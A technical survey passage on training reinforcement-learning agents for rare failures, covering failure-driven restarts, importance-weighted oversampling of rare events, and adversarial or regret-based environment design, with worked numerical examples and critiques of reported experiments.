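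These results support restarts for tasks with distant goals, but they provide little evidence about rare failures, since an agent that succeeds 74 per cent of the time fails often. The averages also leave out training runs in which the agent never reached the goal. Estimating a probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes up to about 740 runs by a standard bound. Each evaluation of all 151 archived states could therefore take about 110,000 runs, more than the 100,000 episodes reported for training, which exclude evaluation runs.

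### Letting losses choose the restarts: Slay the Spire 2

*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) uses a rule that needs much less computation and is based on counting where the agent loses. In Slay the Spire 2, a card game, the player builds a deck over three acts and fights monsters, tougher "elite" enemies and bosses. A win at the highest difficulty takes several hundred decisions. In an early measurement with one character, the boss of the third act accounted for 7 per cent of the decisions but 59 per cent of the losses.

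Restarts begin in one of twelve situations, which are the start of each act and the first decision of a monster, elite or boss fight in each act. Each simulator process keeps up to 16 recent states per situation, stored as a seed and a list of actions. At the beginning of an episode it follows this procedure:

1. With probability 0.5, start an ordinary run. Otherwise, draw a situation from the failure map, which records where ordinary runs end in a loss.
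2. Pick a stored state in that situation with weight 0.1 + 4q(1 − q), where q = (ℓ + 1)/(n + 2) estimates the chance of losing from it after n restarts and ℓ losses.
3. Replay the stored actions, check that the observation matches the original, and let the current policy play on. The replayed actions don't enter the training data.

Every ten updates, the algorithm halves the old counts in the failure map and adds the new losses. A loss in a fight adds 0.65 to that fight's situation and 0.35 to the start of the act, to represent the deck choices made since then. A loss outside a fight counts fully towards the start of the act. A small constant keeps every situation in use. If the third boss caused 59 per cent of the losses, about a third of the restarts would begin at that fight.

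The weight in step 2 provides a practical way to choose how far back to start. A new state has q = 0.5 and a weight of 1.1. The weight falls to about 0.4 after either ten losses or ten wins in ten restarts, so practice moves away from states where it is too late to avoid failure and states that are already safe. However, an outcome may be uncertain because of randomness that no action can change, which can also cause large prediction errors in replay.

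Chen and Xie acknowledge that they don't correct for the shift in start states. Their training algorithm, PPO, corrects only for changes in the policy since it collected the data. They therefore call a restart update a heuristic step towards a higher win rate, and they evaluate only on complete runs from the ordinary start. They also show how counting losses can mislead. Suppose a run has two stages, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The first stage causes 40 per cent of runs to fail and the second 30 per cent, so the failure map gives more weight to the first. But a small increase in a stage's success probability raises the overall win rate more in the second stage (by 0.6 times the increase) than in the first (by 0.5 times).

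To test the rule, they trained two characters from scratch at the lowest difficulty, with three random initialisations per character. Each run used 50 million training decisions.

| Wins in 1,024 held-out complete games, by initialisation | Ordinary starts only | Restarts spread evenly over situations | Failure-driven restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regent | 74, 60, 80 | 54, 54, 106 | 99, 94, 131 |
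| Silent | 114, 28, 29 | 72, 53, 35 | 86, 40, 46 |

With Regent, agents trained with failure-driven restarts won 10.6 per cent of games on average, against 7.0 per cent for both evenly spread restarts and ordinary starts. With Silent, win rates were between 5 and 6 per cent for all three methods. Evenly spread restarts were no better on average than ordinary starts for either character, so restarting alone was not enough to improve results. The Regent gain is consistent but is based on three initialisations. Silent's results vary so much between initialisations that they could hide an effect of the same size. Replaying the stored actions added about 45 per cent more simulator decisions, which the training budget excluded.

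A later experiment at the highest difficulty suggests that restarting too late may hurt performance. At this difficulty, the player fights two final bosses in a row. Chen and Xie restarted episodes at the second boss, added a reward for each fight and repeated each practised fight four times. Compared with plain continued training, wins in 1,024 games hardly changed for the character Ironclad (141 against 138) but fell for Regent (102 against 138). Because Chen and Xie made all three changes together, the restarts may not have caused the drop.

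Another of their measurements does suggest that practice at the bosses comes too late. For each of 125 losses to the final bosses, they let the agent replay the whole third act 12 times. In 90 cases it lost every replay, probably because the deck it had built in the first two acts was too weak. Many of these runs probably needed a restart in the first or second act, although 12 losses don't prove that a position is hopeless. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of winning each replay would lose all of them 28 per cent of the time.

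### Old failures, real robots and hidden ice

Restart states, like replayed failures, go out of date as the policy changes, and practising from them is then wasted. König and colleagues therefore verify each new policy and extract new regions to restart from. Chen and Xie store states only from ordinary runs, so that restarted runs don't fill the buffers with their own states. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which restarts language models from unsafe partial reasoning, also keeps restarted runs out of its buffer. Invented dangerous states can also be unrepresentative. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a four-legged robot's recovery policy that was trained from randomly sampled near-fall poses, and warns that the states the robot actually reaches can differ, for instance when it ends up face down.

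Nobody can restore a real robot and its surroundings exactly to an earlier state. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) leaves the scene as it is after a failure, returns the arm to its starting pose, and lets the robot learn from the failure and try again. This works for a dropped object but not for a crashed vehicle. On six simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 47.0 to 63.4 per cent, but retrying without learning reached 59.1 per cent, so most of the gain came from the extra attempts.

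Hidden conditions bias learning even in a perfect simulator. A restart doesn't change the odds of what follows if the agent can observe every condition that affects them, but a state saved during an icy crossing includes ice that the agent can't see. If half of all episodes restart near the gate from crossings that ended in a crash on ice, about half of the training data is icy. With the 5,000 penalty, driving fast then appears to return about −2,500, so the vehicle would wrongly learn to drive slowly. A stored random seed can also repeat bad luck, because it fixes later random events unless the designer changes it at the restart.

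The remedy is to redraw the hidden condition at each restart, using its probability given what the agent has observed so far. Suppose the wheels slip early in every icy crossing and in 1 dry crossing in 1,000. After a slip, the chance of ice is about 9 per cent. Restarting just after a slip, with ice in 9 per cent of restarts, would teach the vehicle to slow down when it slips without making it overly cautious elsewhere. If there is no sign of ice before the crash, the correct probability remains 1 in 10,000, and restarts produce no more crashes than ordinary crossings do. The designer then has to make ice more common in the simulator and correct for the change.

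## Raising the probability of rare events in a simulator and reweighting the updates

A designer who makes ice more common in the simulator has to choose how common, then weight the updates so that the agent still learns the value of driving fast under the natural frequency of ice. Importance weighting gives the right average for almost any training frequency, but the noise around that average depends heavily on the frequency chosen.

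### How often the ice should appear

In the yard with the 20,000 penalty, a designer needs about 40,000 episodes at the natural frequency to estimate the average return of driving fast (8.0) with a standard error of 1.

Each outcome contributes its natural probability times its return to the average. Crashes contribute −0.0001 × 20,000 = −2 and dry runs contribute about 10. Call the sizes of these contributions A = 2 and B = 10. If ice appears in training with frequency q, a weighted crash counts as −A/q and a weighted dry run as B/(1 − q). The variance of one weighted episode is then

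A²/q + B²/(1 − q) − 8².

This is also the number of episodes needed for a standard error of 1. Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives q/(1 − q) = A/B, so the best frequency is

q = A/(A + B) = 2/12 = 1/6.

In words, the best training frequency is the rare event's share of the total absolute contribution to the value.

| Training frequency of ice | A crash counts as | A dry run counts as | Episodes for a standard error of 1 |
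| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 (natural) | −20,000 | 10 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | −200 | 10.1 | 437 |
| 0.1 | −20 | 11.1 | 87 |
| 1/6 | −12 | 12 | 80 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 20 | 144 |
| 0.999 | −2 | 9,999 | 100,000 |

At a probability of 1/6, the two weighted outcomes have the same size but opposite signs, and all the remaining noise comes from that difference in sign. If ice earned a bonus of 20,000 instead of causing a crash, both outcomes would count as +12 and a single episode would give the exact answer.

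The designer doesn't need to find the exact optimum, since any frequency from 0.05 to 0.5 needs fewer than 150 episodes. But the optimum depends on the penalty and the policy. With the 5,000 penalty, the optimum is about 1 in 21. For a vehicle that always drives slowly, it is the natural frequency of 1 in 10,000, because ice makes no difference to its return. Oversampling ice therefore reduces noise only for policies that ice affects, and the best frequency changes as the agent learns.

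### Adjusting the frequency while estimating a value

Frank and colleagues built an algorithm that finds this frequency during learning. The designer must know the rare event's true probability ε(s), which does not depend on the agent's action, and be able to change it in the simulator, but needs no other control over the simulator and no knowledge of its other probabilities. The algorithm keeps two running averages per state, T(s) for what rare events contribute to the state's value and U(s) for what everything else contributes. It works as follows:

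1. Set the training probability ε̂(s) to 1/2 in every state.
2. Choose an action with the policy, and trigger the rare event with probability ε̂(s).
3. Compute the step's weight w, which is ε/ε̂ with the event and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) without it.
4. Change V(s) by α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)].
5. If the event occurred, move T(s) towards ε(s)(r + γV(s′)). Otherwise, move U(s) towards (1 − ε(s))(r + γV(s′)).
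6. Set ε̂(s) to |T(s)|/(|T(s)| + |U(s)|), but keep it between a small constant δ and 1 − δ.

For the fast yard vehicle, T would settle at −2 and U at 10, so ε̂ would move from 1/2 to 1/6. The limits in the last step keep both kinds of event in the data even if an early estimate of T or U is close to zero.

The update in step 4 applies the weight w to the learning target but not to V(s). A designer could instead multiply the whole temporal-difference error by w. The average update would be the same, because the weights average 1, but the variance would differ. With ice in 1 training episode in 10 and the estimate already at 8, the variance of the error is 87 under the published rule and about 44 when the weight covers the whole error. Weighting the whole error gives the lowest variance, 16, when ice appears in half of the training episodes. The best amount of oversampling therefore depends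 on whether the weight covers the target or the whole error, even for a single policy.

Frank and colleagues prove that when each state has its own value estimate, the estimates converge to the policy's true values. The proof requires that the process eventually moves among the same set of states, wherever it starts. For linear approximations, which compute values from features of the state, they prove that the estimates converge to those that ordinary temporal-difference learning would reach with rare events at their natural frequency.

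Their first experiment used randomly generated processes with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the process entered with probability 0.001 per step. Ordinary rewards averaged about 1, and the reward for entering the rare state averaged 10,000. Standard temporal-difference learning received 2,300 simulated steps for every step of the new algorithm, enough for a 90 per cent chance of at least one rare event, but it still had larger errors over 70 runs. The new algorithm did almost as well as an older one that needs to know and control every transition probability. However, the rare event in this experiment was a bonus. The yard calculation shows that bonuses are easier to handle than crashes, because weighting can make the contributions equal in sign as well as size.

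In the second experiment, a planning program builds a telecommunications network between ten North American cities and earns money for delivering traffic. Each link fails about once in four years and stays down for around 12 hours, during which undelivered traffic incurs large penalties. The program builds a tree, the cheapest kind of network, so any failed link cuts some cities off from the others. The algorithm settled on a training probability of 0.155 per day for a failure somewhere in the network, about 17 times the natural probability that Frank and colleagues used. Its value estimate converged quickly, while the ordinary estimate fluctuated widely and reached the same value only in longer runs.

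The policy was fixed in both experiments, so the planning program never learned to add a spare link. The results show that weighted oversampling measures the cost of failures efficiently, but not whether it helps an agent avoid them.

### Letting the noise in the gradient choose the frequency

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) applied the idea to a policy that keeps changing, in a method called OFFER (off-environment reinforcement learning). The designer gives the algorithm environment variables, such as wind or friction, and the algorithm alternates between learning the policy and learning a proposal distribution f for those variables.

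For the policy update, it runs an episode under f and computes the trajectory weight

W = [p(s₁)/f(s₁)] · ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)/f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where the product runs over the steps of the episode. The policy's action probabilities do not appear in W because the same policy chose the actions in both the numerator and the denominator. The gradient estimate is

W · Σ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) (Qₜ − b),

where Qₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards and b is a baseline, a reference value that reduces noise without changing the average. The algorithm also scales the learning rate separately for each policy parameter. Parameters that matter only in rare events may receive gradients a thousand times larger than the others, so no single rate would suit them all.

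OFFER updates the proposal distribution f to minimise the sum of the variances of the gradient's components. After each episode, it makes that episode more probable under f, in proportion to the square of the episode's weighted gradient. Episodes that produce large updates therefore become more common in training, and their weights shrink to compensate.

The frequency that minimises the variance of the gradient can be very different from the one that is best for estimating a value. Suppose the yard policy drives fast half the time, the penalty is 20,000, and the baseline is the average return of 8.5. The variance of the gradient is then lowest when ice appears in about 56 per cent of training episodes, compared with 1/6 for estimating the return of driving fast. At that frequency, the variance of the gradient falls from about 5,000 to about 1.5.

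Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under standard conditions, including that the proposal f is positive everywhere. If f meets these conditions but is a poor choice, learning is slower but still converges to a local optimum.

OFFER was tested on a version of Mountain Car in which, in 1 per cent of episodes, the valley shifted to the right and every penalty was 1,000 times larger. The baseline was the same policy gradient method without the learned proposal, and results were averaged over 48 runs. When the agent could observe which kind of episode it was in, the baseline improved on normal episodes but barely reduced the average penalty, nearly all of which came from the rare episodes. OFFER increased the rare episodes to about 80 per cent of training. It learned more slowly on normal episodes but reached a much lower average penalty.

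In another version, the agent could not observe the shift, making it a hidden condition like invisible ice. OFFER then used about 90 per cent rare episodes. This is close to the 10/11 expected from the contribution rule, since a 1 per cent event with penalties 1,000 times larger contributes about ten times as much as everything else. OFFER again did much better than the ordinary method on average. After a slow start, it also caught up on normal episodes, probably because the two valleys were similar enough for skills to transfer. In the yard, the best speeds on ice and on dry ground conflict, so practice on one would not help with the other.

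A harder version gave OFFER four environment variables. Two of them together triggered the rare event, and the other two made the track slippery or the controls jittery. OFFER raised the probability of both triggers and still beat the ordinary method. In the last test, a three-jointed robot arm had to reach a target without hitting a wall that was usually far away but occasionally close. OFFER learned to avoid the wall in both positions, but the ordinary method did not solve the task.

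All these results are average penalties, so they do not show how often the trained policies failed. The rare event in Mountain Car was also a hundred times more common than ice in the yard. Rarity matters because OFFER, like CeSoR's sampler, has to draw some rare episodes before it can favour them, which takes a long time if the proposal starts at the natural frequencies. Frank and colleagues avoid that wait by starting at 1/2, but their method requires the designer to name the rare event beforehand.

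### Q-learning with server failures

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapts Frank and colleagues' scheme to Q-learning, an algorithm that improves its policy by learning action values. The task comes from edge computing, where servers at mobile base stations run programs for nearby users. As a user moves, a network operator decides which server should run the user's program and whether to keep a backup on another. If the server fails and there is no backup, the user's job does not finish.

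The weight enters in the same place as before. After each step, the algorithm changes the action value by

α[w(r + γ max Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the next actions b. It also keeps the averages T(s) and U(s) and uses them to set the training failure rate. The new difficulty is that this rate, and therefore the weights, now depend on action values that are themselves changing. The convergence proof gets around this by noting that the training probability of each transition times its weight always equals the natural probability, so the average update is the one ordinary Q-learning would make. The algorithm therefore converges to the best policy for the natural failure rate.

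In the experiments, the natural failure rate was 1 per cent per time slot. The penalty for a failure without a usable backup was 4,000 with three base stations and 15,000 with nine, while penalties for communication delays ranged from 2 to 10. In one state of the larger version, the learned value was about −15 with a backup on a different server from the main program, −75 without a backup, and −81 with a backup on the same server. The agent had therefore learned to accept the penalty for having a backup and to place it on a different server.

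When the trained policies ran at the natural failure rate, the weighted method had a lower cost than ordinary Q-learning, both on average and when servers failed. In the larger version, its cost was higher in normal time slots, mainly from storing and moving backups. Siew and colleagues show most of these comparisons only as charts.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of oversampling. Siew and colleagues report that their baselines learned only a uniform or random policy and kept moving programs between servers for no reason. One of those baselines trained without failures, so the rarity of failures can't explain its poor result. The experiment also can't show whether the weights matter. Without a backup, the average penalty from failures in the smaller version is 40 per time slot, far more than the penalty for any delay, so an agent that greatly overestimated the failure rate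 would probably choose backups too. A case like the yard's 5,000 penalty, where an unweighted agent makes the wrong choice, would have tested the weights.

### Why weights explode over long episodes

The yard's ice needs only one weight per crossing, because it is either there or not for the whole episode. A gust that can strike at any step is much harder to handle. Suppose a crossing has 100 steps, a gust has a natural probability of 0.0001 at each one, and the designer raises it to 0.1. A step without a gust gets the weight 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, which looks harmless. But the weight of a whole episode is the product over its steps, and an episode with no gust gets

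(0.9999/0.9)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37,000.

Gust-free episodes make up 99 per cent of natural crossings but only about 1 in 38,000 training episodes. A typical training episode has ten gusts and a weight of about 10⁻²⁶. Around 97 per cent of batches of 1,000 episodes would contain no gust-free crossing. The weighted average is still unbiased, but only because a very rare batch with an enormous weight makes up for all the others.

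A common measure of the information lost to reweighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative. The table shows it for three training probabilities.

| Training probability of a gust, per step | Episodes with at least one gust | Weight of an episode with none | Effective share of the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
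| 0.001 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 2.7 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 99.997% | 37,000 | 1 in 37,000 |

The simplest remedy is to lower q. Raising the probability only tenfold, to 0.001 per step, produces a gust in about 1 in 10 training episodes and keeps the weights close to 1. It is therefore better to choose the frequency per episode first and calculate the probability per step from it.

Another remedy is to alter only one random draw per episode. For ice or the weather, this is the draw at the start of the episode. For gusts, the designer can pick one of the 100 steps at random and raise the gust probability to 0.1 at that step alone. The correct weight is the episode's natural probability divided by its probability under the altered simulator, averaged over the 100 possible choices of step. A crossing without a gust gets a weight of 1.11 and a crossing with one gust gets about 0.09, so the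 weights do not become very large.

The designer can also mix in natural episodes. If a share m of training episodes comes from the natural distribution and the rest from an altered distribution g, the weight is

p/(m·p + (1 − m)·g),

which can never exceed 1/m. With half the episodes natural, no weight is above 2, and this limit adds no bias. It only works if every episode gets this combined weight, whichever distribution it came from. CeSoR's separate weights for natural and tilted episodes do not have this limit.

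Mixing protects the estimate from a bad choice of g but does not make g useful. In the gust example with q = 0.1, almost all episodes in the altered half have many gusts and therefore weights of practically zero. The designer would effectively learn only from the natural half, despite simulating twice as many episodes.

Algorithms that learn from single steps avoid a product of weights when they store values in a table, because each update uses one weight. But many of them speed up learning with eligibility traces, which pass each error back to earlier states, and Frank and colleagues' traces multiply the weights along the way. A product is also needed when states share parameters, because the altered simulator changes how often each state appears in training. Frank and colleagues can leave out this second product only by assuming that normal and rare states have no features in common.

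### Failure rates from recent work

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a trained agent fails, which few of the experiments so far do. The agent is Go2, a simulated four-legged robot that walks over difficult terrain. He, Tian and colleagues train a failure predictor on the robot's own runs and use its scores to choose among 10,000 terrain cells. They mix in some uniform sampling so that every cell keeps a positive probability of being chosen.

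They start from the rule that the least noisy proposal samples each scenario in proportion to its natural probability times the size of its gradient. Since they cannot easily measure that gradient, they use the predicted risk instead. Predicted risk can be high where the gradient is small, for instance when a failure is unavoidable. As with Uesato and colleagues' estimator, reweighting can still correct the updates when the predicted risk is inaccurate.

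They draw training batches from the stored data in proportion to the weights, instead of multiplying the updates by the weights. This leaves the loss function unchanged, which is convenient for large robot models. The correction is only approximate when the stored data is finite, and it does not undo other distortions in the training procedure, such as filtering runs by their return.

This training produces a specialist policy for dangerous situations. A gate switches control to the specialist when the predicted risk passes a threshold. Otherwise, the original policy stays in control.

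| Go2 policy | Failure rate per 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Original policy | 3.58 |
| Extra training on randomly collected data, best round | 3.57 |
| The same with a gate | 3.38 |
| Guided training, round 3 | 2.48 |
| Guided training, round 6 | 2.43 |
| Round 6 with a lower gate threshold | 1.47 |

The overall reduction is 59 per cent, in a setting where failures are rare by the standards of this field. A little over half of the reduction came with the guided training. The rest came from lowering the gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, without further changing the specialist. The guided and random versions also differed in their training settings and in how much data they accumulated, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of scenarios.

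A robot-arm test gives cleaner evidence for guided training, though failures in this test are common. After 12 rounds with the same optimiser settings, and with the specialist in control throughout, the failure rate was 2.34 per cent with guided training and 3.36 per cent with random collection. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of the weighted resampling from that of collecting more dangerous scenarios, so it is unclear how the robots would have done without the correction.

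In two other benchmarks, the specialist alone failed more often than the original policy, with failure rates of 2.13 against 1.87 per cent in LIBERO and 16.3 against 14.4 per cent in RoboTwin. Only the combination with the gate improved on the original. A small classification experiment in the same paper may explain why. With the batch size and the proportion of critical examples held fixed, making the critical examples more varied and the normal ones less varied raised accuracy on unfamiliar critical cases from 45 to 77 per cent, but lowered accuracy on normal cases from 92 to 71 per cent. Weights can make a few normal examples count for more, but they add no variety, which is another reason to mix in plenty of natural episodes.

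In the paper's physical test, a robot arm moved bananas in 50 trials, and the weighted failure rate fell from 11.2 to 3.7 per cent. Because the weights were uneven, the effective sample size was only 12.4, so the real improvement could be much smaller or larger.

For driving, University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports a 90 per cent improvement in a vehicle's safety performance after training on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses were about a thousand times more common than crashes in the simulated tests. The announcement does not give the crash rates behind the 90 per cent, which could mean a fall from 1 crash in 100 trips to 1 in 1,000, or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Henry Liu, who directs the university's test facility, also describes a seesaw problem, in which training fixes one weakness but another appears later.

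### What the designer has to know and control

The weights require the natural probability p, and running more episodes does not correct an error in it. If the designer thinks ice is twice as common as it is, the weighted average doubles the contribution of crashes. In the yard example, overestimating p by slightly more than a factor of two reverses the decision when the penalty is 5,000, and underestimating it by that much reverses the decision when the penalty is 20,000.

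The probability of a failure can be misjudged even in a well-understood system. Frank and colleagues put the daily chance of a failure in their nine-link network at 0.00896, but nine independent links that each fail once in 1,460 days would give about 0.0062. If the lower figure were correct, weights based on the higher one would overstate the effect of failures by about 45 per cent. Frank and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could learn the probability from data, but they expect this to be difficult in practice. A designer who is unsure of the probability can at least reweight the same simulated episodes for several plausible values and check whether the same speed is still better.

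The method also needs a simulator in which the designer can control the rare event and calculate how much more likely they have made it. Wind, friction and server failures usually meet this condition. It is much harder to meet for pedestrian behaviour, unless the designer has a model that assigns probabilities to what pedestrians do.

Finally, the importance-weight identity requires every scenario to have a positive probability, but this doesn't guarantee that each one will appear in a finite training run. If the proposal draws a certain kind of ice once in 100,000 episodes and training lasts 10,000, the agent will probably never see it, and He and colleagues point out that resampling can't recover a scenario that the algorithm never selected. OFFER can discover which environment variables matter, but only among those the designer has included. If the simulator has a setting for wind and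 none for ice, OFFER may train a vehicle that handles gusts well but still crashes on ice.

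## Training against generated environments and perturbations

An adversary chooses the hazards in adversarial training, as in adaptive stress testing, but the agent also learns, so the hazards change as it improves. The adversary may push a robot, add noise to its sensors, steer another car into the agent's path or generate a new environment.

### The zero-sum game

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) gave the standard version in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, where the adversary applied forces to simulated robots. If π is the agent's policy and ψ the adversary's, the objective is

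max over π of min over ψ of E[R(π, ψ)],

where R is the agent's return. The game is zero-sum, because whatever the agent loses, the adversary gains. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary to lower the agent's return.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent to raise it.

This objective does not include natural frequencies. If the adversary decides whether there is ice in the yard, the worst return from driving fast is −5,000 or −20,000, depending on the penalty, and the worst from driving slowly is 9. The agent should therefore always drive slowly under either penalty, even if ice naturally formed only once in a billion crossings.

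A stronger adversary can stop the agent from learning. Suppose the adversary can also block the only gate with a lorry, and a blocked crossing returns 0 at any speed. Once the agent drives slowly, ice no longer lowers its return, so the adversary does best by blocking the gate. After that, the agent's return in training is 0 whatever it does.

### Regret

Regret is the gap between the best return that any policy could achieve in an environment e and the return of the agent's own policy:

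Regret(π, e) = max over π′ of R(π′, e) − R(π, e).

An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by blocking the gate, because the best possible return is then also 0. It has to find environments where the agent fails but another policy would do better. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* develops several methods based on this principle under the name unsupervised environment design. These methods are meant to produce a policy whose largest regret across all environments is as small as possible.

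| Yard with the 5,000 penalty | Ice | No ice | Blocked gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible return | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Regret of driving fast | 5,009 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of driving slowly | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Using regret excludes the impossible cases but still produces an overly cautious policy. Regret compares the vehicle with the best policy for each column, but the real vehicle cannot tell ice from dry ground. If it drives fast with probability x, its regret is 5,009x on ice and 1 − x on dry ground. The larger regret is minimized when the two are equal, at x = 1/5,010. A vehicle trained to minimize it would therefore drive slowly in all but 1 of 5,010 crossings on average, although driving fast every time is best at the natural frequency of ice.

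The adversary's side of this game also has an exact solution, which is to put ice in 1 episode in 5,010. That is the break-even frequency, which depends on the penalty and not on how often ice really forms. (SAMPLR, a method in the same thesis, addresses this by restoring the natural odds of hidden conditions.)

### How PAIRED and prioritised level replay estimate regret

Nobody knows the best possible return in a newly generated environment, so practical methods estimate it. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second agent, the antagonist, for this purpose. The antagonist and the main agent, called the protagonist, both attempt each environment the generator builds. The estimated regret is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

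The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents drive fast onto ice and crash, the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is 5,009, so the generator gets no reward for producing more ice. The generator can also increase estimated regret through differences between the agents that have little to do with difficulty. In a car-racing task, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* shows that PAIRED drifted towards simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. Adding a store of earlier tracks for replay brought back more complex ones.

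Luck can also inflate the estimate, because a common version compares the antagonist's best episode in an environment with the protagonist's average. Suppose a generated yard has ice in 1 crossing in 10 and both agents always drive fast. The antagonist's best return is 10 and the protagonist's average is −491, so the estimated difference is 501 even though their policies are identical.

Prioritised level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel published in 2021, needs neither an antagonist nor a trained generator. It works on levels, which are individual environment layouts:

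1. Either generate a new random level or draw an old one from the store.
2. Let the agent play it, and train on the episode.
3. Score the level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates, and store the score.
4. Draw old levels mainly by the rank of their scores, with a share reserved for levels that the agent has not played for a long time.

For small mazes, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* bases 30 per cent of the replay probability on how long ago the agent last played a level. The rest is proportional to 1/rank¹⁰, so nearly all of it goes to the level with the highest current score. The thesis also compares prioritised replay with uniform sampling on 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Prioritised replay significantly narrowed the gap between training and test returns in 7 of them. This comparison measures generalisation to new levels and does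 not count rare failures.

As in replay of single transitions, a large value error can come from chance rather than large regret, so a level with hidden ice would keep a high score. Some later versions count only positive errors, on the reasoning that a better result than expected shows room for improvement. If the vehicle's estimate for driving fast is 9.5, a dry crossing has an error of +0.5, while a crash has a large negative error and scores zero, so the method would instead replay dry yards and neglect icy ones. Such a bias may partly explain why automatic track selection showed the agent less ice than random selection would have in Jiang and colleagues' driving experiment.

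Another version subtracts the agent's current value estimate from the best return the agent has achieved on that level. Like RARE's estimate, this one cannot distinguish levels that the agent has never handled well from levels that no agent could handle.

A later form of prioritised level replay uses new random levels only for scoring and trains the agent only on replayed ones. With this change, the policy provably has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium and the scores are exact regret. But *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores used in practice tracked the agent's success rate, not its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The paper instead scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which favours levels that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes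 fails. Chen and Xie's restart rule for Slay the Spire 2 uses the same product.

### An adversary with a limited budget

Recent driving studies mostly limit the adversary directly instead of estimating regret. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic while an adversary tampers with its sensor readings. An episode lasts up to 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in at most 5 of them. At each step, the adversary observes the true state, the car's intended acceleration and the number of attacks it has left, then decides whether to attack. If it attacks, it chooses a target acceleration, and an optimiser looks for a small change to the sensor readings that makes the car's policy produce it.

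In CARRL, the adversary receives 1 for a collision and nothing otherwise, while the car earns reward for speed and loses 1 for a collision, so the game is not zero-sum. Wei and colleagues argue that a zero-sum adversary would waste attacks on slowing the car down. Because attacks are scarce, CARRL stores attacked and normal steps in separate buffers and draws half of every batch from each. It also limits how much the policy's action probabilities may differ between true and altered readings.

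| Largest change to a sensor reading | Collisions, PPO | Collisions, best other baseline | Collisions, CARRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82% | 32% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 51% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90% | 61% | 39% |

The paper claims to reduce collisions by at least 22.66 per cent. This figure is the percentage-point difference between 61.33 and 38.67 in the last row.

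Only the first row covers ordinary simulated traffic. There, CARRL was not measurably safer than PPO but drove 15 per cent slower, averaging 10.98 metres per second against 12.97. Wei and colleagues consider the lower speed acceptable for the sake of caution. But zero collisions in 500 test episodes for each of five training runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 1 in 800, so the test is too small to show whether the slower car is safer in normal traffic or only over-cautious.

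The other rows use the adversary that CARRL trained against and the baselines did not, which gives CARRL a large advantage. Wei and colleagues also varied the traffic density, but kept this adversary. The test closest to a new opponent used the same adversary without its attack budget. In that test, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83 per cent lower than that of a version trained on unlimited attacks, but its success rate, the share of episodes in which the car completed the turn without a collision, was also 6.5 per cent lower. If both figures are percentage points, about 33 more episodes in 100 ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn under CARRL, which also suggests over-caution.

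The attack budget seems to help in normal conditions. The version trained on unlimited attacks performed worse when not under attack, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its lack of clean training data. DARRL, an earlier method that also trains on continuous attacks, collided in 18 per cent of attack-free episodes.

### An adversary that stays close to recorded traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps the zero-sum game but penalises the adversary for unlikely behaviour. Its method, ADV-0, starts from a generator that learned to predict the paths of vehicles in recorded traffic. Training repeats four steps:

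1. The generator proposes several future paths for another vehicle.
2. A geometric rule estimates the agent's return against each path. It uses the agent's recent trajectories, which avoids a new simulation for every candidate.
3. For pairs of paths with clearly different estimates, the algorithm makes the more harmful one more probable, with a penalty for moving away from the original generator.
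4. The agent trains against one of the proposed paths, with more harmful paths more likely to be picked.

In theory, the best adversary for this objective draws a path y with probability

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ),

where p(y) is the path's probability under the original generator, J(y) is the agent's return against it, and τ, the temperature, sets how much likelihood matters. Near τ = 0 the adversary always takes the most harmful option, and the trained agents did worse, probably because the adversary overwhelmed them early on. At a high temperature the attacks were too weak to expose the agent's failures consistently.

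The experiments used a simulator to replay scenes of city driving recorded in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The table gives crash rates averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms with five runs each. CAT and SAGE are other methods of generating dangerous traffic.

| Traffic in the test | Trained with ADV-0 | Trained with CAT | Trained without an adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic | 15.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
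| ADV-0's adversary | 28.9% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| CAT's adversary | 27.1% | 31.3% | 36.8% |
| SAGE's adversary | 26.3% | 30.7% | 33.9% |
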